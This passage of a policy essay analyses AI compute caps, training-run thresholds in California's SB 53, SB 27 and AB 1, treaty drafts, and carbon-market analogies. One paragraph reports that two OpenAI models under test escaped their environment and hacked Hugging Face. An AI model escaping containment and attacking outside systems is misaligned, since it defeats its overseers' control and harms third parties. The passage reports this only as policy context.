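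In 2025, Barnett made the first attempt to measure how much computation this research takes. The study covers 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware, then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various caps. A cap equal to the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

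Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. They did the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. Developing ZeRO, a method for splitting a large model across chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s but hardly any operations, so the eight-chip ceiling would have blocked it even though no FLOP budget would have.

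Several limitations of the study make caps look weaker than they would probably be. The original papers describe the experiments that worked, but not the failed attempts or the earlier research they build on. Other teams often had to test an idea at larger scale before developers trusted it, and Barnett did not count that computation either. The study also omits post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which run the largest experiments. Other limitations make caps look stronger, because researchers with limited compute would stop unpromising experiments sooner and might choose different problems.

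The computation used in these papers has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, half of the innovations in 2028, excluding those that need hardly any computation, would take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. A fixed budget would therefore block a growing share of new research, even as existing algorithms made better use of the computation it allowed.

Barnett's count gives every innovation the same weight. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried to measure how much each one contributes. They used the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computation the old method would need to match the new one. They also separated compute-independent advances, which help equally at every scale, from compute-dependent advances, which show their main benefit only in large models.

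| Advance | Compute-equivalent gain | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20× to 50× | Dependent |
| Mixture of experts (uses only part of the model for each word) | 7× to 11× | Dependent |
| Sparse attention (compares each word with fewer others) | 4.8× to 7× | Dependent |
| Rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order) | 1.7× | Independent |
| Layer normalisation (keeps internal values in a stable range) | 1.7× | Independent |

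If these estimates are roughly right, the half of innovations that are possible under a strict cap could account for much less than half of the progress. The Transformer is the clearest case. Its development took eight chips of a 2016 model and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 4% of the monthly budget of 10²¹ FLOP that Barnett gives as an example. A cap of that size would not have prevented its invention, but developers would have had far less to gain from it and little reason to notice how good it was.

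Sanderson and colleagues tested their categories by training two small models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the smaller model, rotary embeddings and layer normalisation each gave a gain of nearly 1.9, while sparse attention and a related method made training less efficient, with gains of 0.5 and 0.7. In the larger model, sparse attention and the related method nearly matched the baseline of 1, at 0.96 and 0.93. This fits the theory, but neither of these supposedly compute-dependent methods ever beat the baseline, and even the larger model was tiny by commercial standards. The compute-independent methods also helped less in the larger model, where their combined gain, with a third method added, was 1.8, compared with 3.5 in the smaller one.

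In the paper, Sanderson and colleagues emphasise that progress would continue even if computing power were frozen tomorrow, so controls on hardware are not enough. But a member of the team wrote in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances had needed a lot of computation to develop and validate, which makes a runaway improvement in software harder to achieve. Both can be true, because a cap would not stop algorithmic progress but would probably slow it.

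Estimates of how much slower come from models of the research process, and they vary enormously. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

where E is the computation spent on experiments, λ is how strongly research responds to it, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows steadily, so does A. If a cap freezes E, the growth rate of A falls as A rises, and solving the equation gives

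A = (1 + β·r·t)^(1/β)

where r is the growth rate at the moment of the freeze, about 1.1 for algorithms that were tripling in efficiency each year. With constant tripling, a hundredfold gain in efficiency takes 4.2 years. With E frozen, it takes about 8 years if β is 0.25, 16 years if β is 0.5 and 90 years if β is 1. Past growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β, so it can't settle which of these is right.

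Even the shortest of these delays would nearly double the life of a training limit. But neither a training limit nor a share cap freezes E. Only an aggregate cap on research would. The equation also leaves out human researchers. In a version the paper sketches that includes them, a compute slowdown has a weaker effect unless the growth of research staff slows too. The paper tests only one part of its theory, by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The length of tasks the models could handle rose with training compute roughly as the theory predicts.

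*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes nearly the opposite assumption about ideas. In its model, research becomes ten times as fast, for the same amount of compute, as AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. Compute matters less, since quadrupling it only doubles the pace. Under these assumptions, the advance takes about 18 months at full speed and about 31 months if research compute stays at its starting level. The cap would delay the outcome by about a year, but progress would still speed up under it.

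The main difference between the two models is whether better AI makes research easier faster than ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate this. They calculated that AI progress would accelerate without growth in compute or staff if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reports gave about 9%. At that rate, algorithmic progress would gradually slow under a cap that froze compute, if the number of researchers stayed the same. But the figure has been rising, and they say it could reach 15% soon.

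It is also unclear whether AI systems that do research could make up for missing chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily companies can replace research compute with labour. Their basic model suggests that the two are good substitutes, so extra researchers could make up for a cap. But when they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour could hardly replace compute at all. AI researchers also run on chips, so a cap on all research compute would limit their numbers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably need to restrict some AI research directly to hold back progress for more than a few months.

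### Scarcity and efficiency

A cap could also raise g, because developers who can't get more operations have a stronger reason to use them efficiently. People often cite DeepSeek as evidence. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800, a weaker chip than the H100. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used about 31 million H100 hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, and Sanderson and colleagues judge that V3 performs as well or better. On these numbers, DeepSeek was 11 times as efficient as Meta, which had far better access to chips.

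Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and there are reasons for caution even if they are accurate. The comparison with Meta's model flatters V3, since many researchers think Meta used a lot of computation to make up for less efficient algorithms. V3 also came out five months later, and ordinary progress over that time would have made it about 1.6 times as efficient if efficiency grows threefold a year, or 2.6 times if it grows tenfold. Ho thinks distillation from other companies' models may have helped DeepSeek catch up with OpenAI's early reasoning model, and that gain would have come from those companies' computation. DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money, and did not describe the shortage as a help.

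Comparisons across many developers give little support to the idea that scarce computation makes companies more efficient. Mertens and colleagues estimated how much performance each company got from a given amount of computation, adjusting for each model's release date. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft, which had no shortage of chips, was 60 times as efficient. All ten major developers in the study were more efficient than the small ones, which presumably had the least computation. Synthetic training data, meaning text written by other models, may explain much of Microsoft's figure. Companies with smaller models appeared to be more efficient, but the difference was not statistically significant.

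People have improved algorithms on fixed hardware in an informal contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Participants try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s, the same number of chips as in Barnett's hypothetical ceiling. Gundlach, who describes the contest in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, warns that contestants tailor their methods to the test and that the contest can't reveal gains that appear only at larger scale.

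A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that researchers without enough computation generally turn to small adjustments that have no lasting value, and skip the trial and error behind most real advances. In the commenter's view, much of what looks like clever thinking in the history of AI depended on cheap computation.

A cap could raise or lower g, and lowering it could change the outcome more. If scarcity pushed the yearly gain from 3-fold to 4-fold, a limit at a hundredth of the required computation would last 3.3 years instead of 4.2. If the loss of large experiments cut the gain to 1.5-fold, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for small runs, the limit would last more than 11 years.

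## Limits on the size of a training run

The compute figures that governments have put into law so far are coverage thresholds, which impose duties but don't forbid anything. Better algorithms can bring a strong model below such a threshold, just as they can bring it below the limit set by a ban. In December 2026, a leading AI company disclosed that most of its recent models were already below a coverage threshold.

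### The thresholds in force

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition published by the California Department of Technology counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change the developer makes. It does not mention failed experiments or the operations a larger model uses to generate training data, so a small model distilled from a large one may fall below the threshold.

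Every developer above the threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law also requires "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵, a tenth of California's. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above that figure poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard it against theft. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can apply the same classification to a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it.

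The Commission can also amend the figure through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware among the reasons for an amendment. California's legislature kept that power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that provision when they narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Instead, the Department of Technology has to recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department took comments until June 2026. As of August, the state's register of agency reports showed no filing under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

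The department must consider whether developers can tell before training starts that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Both criteria favour a count of operations over a test of abilities, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The department must also consider similar thresholds elsewhere, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that American bills often use a high one. The legislators who passed SB 53 recognised that the threshold could eventually miss some dangerous models. The law's text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and might then need new legislation.

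### Strong models below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimated how much computation the company's Claude models took to train. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced what AI could do, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some clearly less. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that AI companies normally keep such figures secret and that McCandlish accepted a competitive disadvantage in publishing them. The count includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

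McCandlish spoke of most models but did not say which ones. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, such as Claude Fable, having used more than 10²⁶, and guesses that several models in the smaller Opus line used less. If Nesov is right, SB 53 still covers Anthropic, because one model above the threshold makes its developer a frontier developer. But duties that attach to a particular model would not apply to Anthropic's models below the threshold, including some that competitors with bigger budgets may have struggled to match.

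A fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated at the rates of algorithmic progress that researchers have estimated. SB 53 became law in September 2025. Matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP that month would take about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026 if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, or about 7 × 10²⁴ if they became ten times as efficient. Anthropic supported 10²⁶ in 2025 as a starting point, and has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. On this arithmetic, the lower figure would roughly restore the law's original coverage, which would then shrink at the same rate as before.

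McCandlish expects the problem to get worse as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, since capabilities could then improve faster without larger training runs. McCandlish thinks rules should also take account of what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so a lower threshold might affect it more than most of them. It can't check this without their figures.

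The evidence is weak for McCandlish's other claim, that the 10²⁶ threshold caused a gap in the law's coverage. In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, and the company disclosed it voluntarily. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then asked for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. That request suggests that the models' stage of development, more than their size, kept the incident outside the law.

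The harm may also have been too small to require a report. The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause 50 deaths or serious injuries. The office of state Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether companies had to report any of the past year's incidents (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*).

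### Objections to a lower threshold

AB 1, a bill Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ and expand the definition of catastrophic risk to include a single death or serious injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, also thinks the law should cover more companies.

David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, objects to the 10²⁵ figure. In October he criticised a federal bill that used it, which he said Anthropic had written. In the post, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for companies truly at the frontier, but predicted that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP used to train leading models. EconoTimes'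 *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) describes how smaller firms and independent developers would have to pay for safeguards meant for much stronger systems, a cost that richer companies could absorb more easily.

Sacks and McCandlish could both be right about the numbers, since one described the largest training runs and the other described most of a single company's releases. But if some models that advance the field take less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a developer can be at the frontier while using far less than 10²⁷. A threshold at 10²⁷ would probably have missed most of the strongest models of 2026.

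Sacks's worry about smaller developers becomes more serious with time. At the H100 rental price used earlier, and with chips running at full speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7.6 million. If the cost falls in line with price-performance, it will be about $1 million in five years. Leading developers will meanwhile need fewer operations for a model of any given quality. Over time, a fixed threshold will therefore cover more small developers, whose models are ordinary by the standards of the day, and miss more of the strong models it was meant to cover. Lowering the threshold would cover more of those strong models, but also more small developers.

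A revenue test solves much of this problem. SB 53 places its heaviest duties only on "large frontier developers", which must have more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the legislature lowered only the compute threshold, a start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would have to report serious incidents but would not become a large frontier developer. Cheaper chips do not push a company over a revenue threshold, though inflation and growth eventually can.

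### Thresholds and surplus allowances

A compute threshold above what a strong model needs resembles an oversupplied carbon cap. Lawmakers base the number on what firms use at the time, then a cheaper way of getting the same result appears and the rule stops affecting the activity it was written for. Better algorithms had this effect on California's threshold, as natural gas did on the carbon cap in the north-eastern United States. People also found out in similar ways. Traders thought European allowances were scarce until governments published verified emissions in April 2006, and outsiders thought leading models needed more than 10²⁶ FLOP until a company published its own figures.

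In a carbon market, everyone could see the problem in the price within days. A coverage threshold has no allowances and therefore no price, so regulators learn that it has become too high only if developers tell them or somebody estimates the size of the developers' training runs. Anthropic's models could have stayed below the threshold for years without any visible sign.

A limit set too high is also easier to correct when there are no allowances. Europe's carbon market entered 2014 with about 2.1 billion spare allowances, and lowering the cap could not remove them. A developer that trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, under California's threshold of 10²⁶, cannot save the unused 6 × 10²⁵ for a later run. If California lowered the threshold to 10²⁵, the new one would apply in full from the day it took effect.

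A coverage threshold is not meant to reduce compute use, so being below it does not mean a developer has cut its use. Nor is the disclosure evidence that demand for compute has fallen. Epoch AI's estimates, quoted earlier, put the growth in OpenAI's total computing power at about fourfold a year, and companies can use the added compute for experiments, serving customers or many medium-sized runs without starting a very large one.

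The closest carbon-market equivalent to a coverage threshold is probably the rule that decides which sites take part. A site just below the EU scheme's 20-megawatt line pays nothing. Both rules give firms a reason to stay slightly under the line, because crossing it brings all the obligations at once. But a model just under a compute threshold can be several times as capable as one of the same size two years earlier, while advances in boiler design do not raise the emissions of a 15-megawatt boiler.

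### Treaty drafts that ban runs above 10²⁴

Two drafts of an international treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Leading developers use far more than that, so the limit would bind from the first day. If a government had instead turned SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ into a training limit, most Claude models of 2026 would have been legal, and the limit would not have constrained the developers of such models.

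The earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would require member states to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safety rules, such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. A run of 10²¹ FLOP costs about $760 at the October 2026 price of an H100, so these rules would now apply to students and hobbyists as well as companies.

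Miotti's draft also prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence at any level of compute. This matters if a dangerous system turns out to need less than 10²⁴ FLOP, though regulators would have to recognise it by something other than its training compute. The ban on possession is unusually broad. Governments would have to stop people from keeping copies of DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, because it took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

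Miotti expected the thresholds to become outdated. The draft describes both as imperfect proxies, and the treaty text states that dangerous AI will need less computing power over time because of better algorithms and new ways of prompting models. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold. An international agency, to be negotiated later, would adjust both thresholds and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The text does not lower the thresholds automatically, so they would stay the same if the parties could not agree.

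Another weakness of the draft is that it counts only 32-bit operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored in 32 binary digits. Developers now train models largely with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, which take less memory and are faster to compute with. A developer could argue that a run of 10²⁵ 8-bit operations contains hardly any operations that the treaty limits. SB 53 avoids this problem by counting integer and floating-point operations of any size.

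The second draft, a treaty that Scher and colleagues published for MIRI in November 2025, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Both rules cover only new runs, so people could keep using current AI systems. The treaty would separately limit post-training to 10²³ FLOP. Otherwise, a developer could take an existing model trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP and improve it with almost 10²⁴ more. California's definition instead adds later training to the original total.

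Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they think a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. They also point out that many near-frontier models of 2025 were only slightly above it. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the limit in training, and OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss-120B used about five times.

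That closeness makes the limit less strict than it looks. By December 2026, 13 months after the draft appeared, matching DeepSeek-R1 would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if algorithms had improved threefold a year and about 3 × 10²³ if they had improved tenfold. The faster rate is probably the better guide, because developers can study R1 and train on its answers. A developer within the limit could therefore soon produce new models as good as R1. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at the limit could be much more capable by the time any agreement took effect. The parties could change the figures during or after the negotiations, and the draft also restricts research on algorithms.

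Anthropic's disclosure shortens the estimate of how long a 10²⁴ FLOP limit would hold. If the strongest models need 10²⁷ FLOP, the erosion formula gives 6.3 years until a model of the same quality fits under the limit at threefold yearly gains, and 3.0 years at tenfold. If they need 10²⁶, it gives 4.2 and 2.0 years. At 3 × 10²⁵, which is possible for the Claude models that used clearly less than 10²⁶, it gives 3.1 and 1.5 years.

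backslashN draws a bleaker conclusion. Some proposals would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. backslashN thinks that the day when unmonitored computing power becomes dangerous is close and may already have come. The second possibility seems unlikely under the limits that Scher and colleagues propose. The largest cluster they would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, would need about 200 years at full speed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 60 years for one of 3 × 10²⁵. A hidden project would have to assemble thousands of chips to finish in a few months. But the margin is at least ten times smaller than it would be if leading models needed 10²⁷.

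### The exemption in SB 27

SB 27, which state senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would limit AI research without limiting the size of any training run. The bill uses a FLOP count to define which companies it covers. It applies to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and has spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, describe two main provisions, both of which would start on 1 April 2027.

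The first is a research compute cap, which limits the percentage of its compute that a company may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second is a deployment lag. For a set period after a company last changes a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it may only train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. It may not use the model to automate its own AI research. The bill does not yet set the percentage or the length of the lag.

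Neither provision covers models below 10²⁵ FLOP, and Lifland and colleagues consider this one of the bill's two main faults. A company barred from using its newest large model for research could train a new model just below the threshold and use that instead. They think algorithms probably already improve fast enough for such a model to beat the older, larger models that the lag would allow.

How right they are depends on how large the older models are and how fast algorithms improve. The table shows how many months it would take for a new model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP to match an older one.

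| Training compute of the older model | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 10²⁶ | 25 | 12 | 7 |
| 10²⁷ | 50 | 24 | 13 |

If the lag is longer than the figure in the table, the exempt model is the better research tool. With a six-month lag and tenfold yearly gains, a new small model would be about as good as a six-month-old model of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but much weaker than one of 10²⁷ FLOP. The claim is therefore too strong if a company's best older models are very large. The rows for smaller models look more relevant since Anthropic's disclosure.

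The rates in the right-hand column are for catching up with a model that already exists. They fit a company copying its own work, which could use its newest large model to write the training data for the small one. The bill bars a company from using a lagged model's output to materially improve frontier architectures or training processes, but it is unclear whether that would include distillation into an exempt model. Lifland and colleagues call the bill's definition of the lag good but somewhat vague.

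The exemption could weaken the compute cap if companies could do all their research on models below the line, where it would not count toward the capped total. Barnett's count of pretraining innovations found that much research on algorithms needs far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A cap with this gap would resemble a carbon cap that firms can meet with outside credits, because the restricted work would continue while the official total stayed low.

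Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. This wouldn't burden small developers in the way Sacks fears, because the bill applies only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on research. But the spending test has the same weakness, since only research on models above 10²⁵ counts towards the $1 billion. A company that moved most of its work below that threshold might escape the bill. A very large developer might also let start-ups use its newest models for AI research, without a lag and outside its own cap, and get the results back.

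The bill also lets each company choose how to count its operations, so a company could report a smaller research share without doing less research. For example, a company with several kinds of chip could run its research on the chips for which its chosen method counts the fewest operations. Independent checks of the companies' reports on how they divide their compute would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

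Even without the exemption, Lifland and colleagues worry that the bill would slow progress too little and too late. One member of their group sees a 50% chance that an AI system will outperform human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the provisions would start. They still think the bill could, quite optimistically, gain a year or so for safety research and for negotiating a more durable slowdown. From July 2027 the state's emergency services office could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways, or set a minimum share of compute for safety work, so a weak cap need not be the only restraint.

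Other supporters accept flaws in SB 27 because they think time is short. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in Mowshowitz (2026), *RTFB*, that a year earlier the risk of poor or overly aggressive implementation would have ruled out an endorsement. Mowshowitz now supports the bill on the grounds that AI systems could be building their own successors within a year. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI backs SB 27 and AB 1 for a similar reason, that good bills should not be rejected for being imperfect. Mowshowitz writes in a later post, Mowshowitz (2026), *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, that much in both bills still needs improvement, especially in SB 27.

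The pseudonymous commentator Roon supports parts of SB 27 but has mixed feelings about the bill because of its limits on the share of compute. Mowshowitz expects critics to call the bills regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the big companies they are supposed to restrain. He replies that the meaningful restrictions apply only to the leading laboratories, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

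Support from the state government makes California more likely to pass some version of these rules. The state's Department of Justice and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsor both bills. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended giving the state power to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

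Congress could still overrule California. A bipartisan draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it, but Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the current draft might conflict with parts of the California bills, including some of their testing rules.

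## How a compute cap could be set above demand

Better algorithms can bring a model below a training limit or a coverage threshold while its developer uses as much compute as ever. An aggregate cap is harder to escape because it counts all compute use. The last step of the argument from carbon markets predicts that allowances will become nearly worthless, which would require total use to stay at or below the cap. In the demand model, better algorithms can cause that only if the elasticity e is below 1 and demand is otherwise growing slowly. But several carbon surpluses came mainly from bad forecasts, a recession and generous allocations by governments rather than from technology, and a compute cap could face all three problems.

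### Forecasts that fail

To set a cap, a regulator has to guess how much companies would use without it. The states that designed the carbon market in the north-eastern United States set a cap that turned out to be about 50% above emissions. Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2019) explained why such errors matter so much in *Expecting the Unexpected*, which studied California's carbon market using only what people knew before it opened. The range of emissions the state might have produced without the market was much wider than the reduction companies could plausibly make at any price politicians would accept. They concluded that the price would very probably end up at the minimum or maximum the regulator enforces, and they expected the same of most carbon markets.

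For example, suppose the cap is 100 units, and emissions without a cap are equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120. Firms cut 5 units if the price rises from the minimum to the maximum. Half the time, emissions would have been below 100 anyway, so there are spare allowances and the price drops to the minimum. Three times in eight, emissions would have been above 105, so even the maximum price can't bring them down to 100. The price settles somewhere in between only one time in eight.

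AI demand is almost certainly harder to forecast than emissions, because small errors in a fast growth rate compound quickly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. The stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022. Those two rates give stocks that differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year, and stocks of 58 and 391 times the starting level after five. A cap based on the forecast would have been too tight in 2025, so errors can run in either direction.

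Forecasts for a year or two ahead also change a lot. In one update of *The Evolving Frontier of Future AI Demand*, a newsletter by the analyst itsericding, the forecast of American compute demand fell by 9% for 2025 but rose by 15% for 2026 and 39% for 2027. The same update forecasts that Chinese demand will grow about eightfold in 2026 and less than threefold in 2027. Further ahead, forecasters disagree about how fast the whole economy will grow. The forecasts collected in tecunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) range from about 1.5% to 18% a year. One forecaster in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* says that by 2040 "my forecasting fails".

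On the other hand, AI users probably respond to price more than companies in carbon markets do. Suppose a regulator sets the cap for year five at 150 times today's use, roughly the middle of the range from 58 to 391 on a log scale. The regulator also promises that an allowance will never cost more than the operation it covers, so users pay at most double. If e is 1, doubling the price halves demand. If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range on that scale, the allowance price is near zero half the time, at its maximum 14% of the time and in between 36% of the time. If e is 0.5, it is at its maximum 32% of the time and in between 18% of the time.

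The result for carbon only partly applies to compute, because compute prices would be between the extremes more often than prices in the carbon example. But a cap set at the middle of the forecast range has an even chance of exceeding demand. To reduce that chance to one in ten, the regulator would have to set the cap at about 70 times today's use, less than half the middle forecast.

### An investment slump

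The financial crisis halved the price of European carbon allowances within months. AI could suffer a similar shock, because the boom depends on a few companies spending more every year. Epoch AI predicted that the largest cloud companies' investment, about $148 billion in the first quarter of 2026, would exceed their cash flow by the third quarter. After that, further growth would depend on the confidence of lenders and shareholders.

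The table shows how far a cap could exceed the stock of chips in a slump. It starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, two thirds of them during that year, and assumes that price-performance keeps improving 49% a year and no chips wear out.

| Millions of H100-equivalents | Start | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap that assumes threefold growth | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 |
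| Stock if spending on chips stays flat | 20 | 40 | 70 | 114 |
| Stock if spending halves and stays there | 20 | 30 | 45 | 67 |

The cap can become non-binding even if spending doesn't fall. If spending stops growing, the cap is nearly five times the stock after three years, and if spending halves, the cap is eight times the stock.

A recession cuts emissions directly, because steelworks make less steel. Compute use probably wouldn't fall in the same way, since companies have already paid for their chips. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, so at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 7 cents an hour. Even with cooling and other running costs, that is a small fraction of the $2.74 an hour it rented for in October 2026. Owners could lower rents a long way before it made sense to switch chips off, and lower rents would attract new users. A cap is therefore most likely to end up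 above demand if it rises in line with expected growth, because a cap frozen at present use would exceed demand only if use fell.

Adopting a cap could also cause the slump. In a forum discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which proposes an international deal to slow AI, a commenter predicted a huge stock market crash on the day of the announcement. The plan begins with a temporary shutdown, and the commenter thinks investors would doubt that governments would ever fully lift it. Another participant replied that investors would also see a good chance of progress resuming soon, and that the plan allows a lot of growth. If the first commenter is right, a regulator who bases the cap on growth before the announcement would be using outdated forecasts.

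### Shortages of chips and power

Compute use can also stay below a cap because companies can't get enough chips or electricity. The nearest equivalent in a carbon market would be a steelworks that has spare allowances because it can't get enough iron ore. A shortage and a slump both push allowance prices towards zero, but a regulator can tell them apart by chip rents, which fall in a slump and rose in the shortage of 2026.

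Electricity could limit AI's growth for longer than chips. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) cites International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and could use more than 945 by 2030, which is growth of about 15% a year. If AI's share of this electricity stayed constant and chips kept getting 40% more efficient each year, AI computing power would grow about 1.6-fold a year. After three years, a cap that assumed threefold annual growth would be more than six times actual use. AI's share is rising, so actual growth will probably be faster for some time, but the share can't rise forever.

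If a scheme lets companies bank allowances, they can save those left unused during a chip shortage and use them later, even though unused chip-hours are lost. Suppose a fixed cap allows 100 units of compute a year, but for three years there are only enough chips for 60. Companies then enter the fourth year with 120 spare allowances. If enough new chips arrive, companies can use 220 units that year under a cap of 100.

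For a regulator who wants to limit capability, a surplus of compute allowances that companies can save is worse than the equivalent carbon surplus. A tonne of carbon dioxide that a factory saves and emits three years later is still one tonne. If algorithms triple in efficiency each year, an operation that a company postpones for three years produces 27 times as much effective compute. Companies would therefore have good reason to save spare allowances, and their price might stay well above zero even while the cap was slack. These savings matter less if the cap rises quickly. If it triples each year, spare allowances equal to half of one year's cap are only 6% of the cap two years later.

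### Generous governments

Governments can also set a cap too high on purpose. In the trial period of Europe's carbon market, each government decided how many allowances its own industries would receive. The Kyoto Protocol let Russia and Ukraine emit as much as they had in 1990, although their industries had since collapsed, which gave them a large surplus of emission rights to sell.

A treaty on compute could produce the same result, because rivals would disagree about how to divide the total. Dividing it according to the chips each country already has would favour the United States, which has received about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with China's 10%. Dividing it by population would favour China. The easiest way to settle such a dispute is to give the weaker side more without taking anything from the stronger. If China insisted on the same allocation as the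 United States, and everyone else kept their current share, the total would be 62% above current use. Demand would catch up in about five months if it tripled each year, but the surplus would remain if growth stalled.

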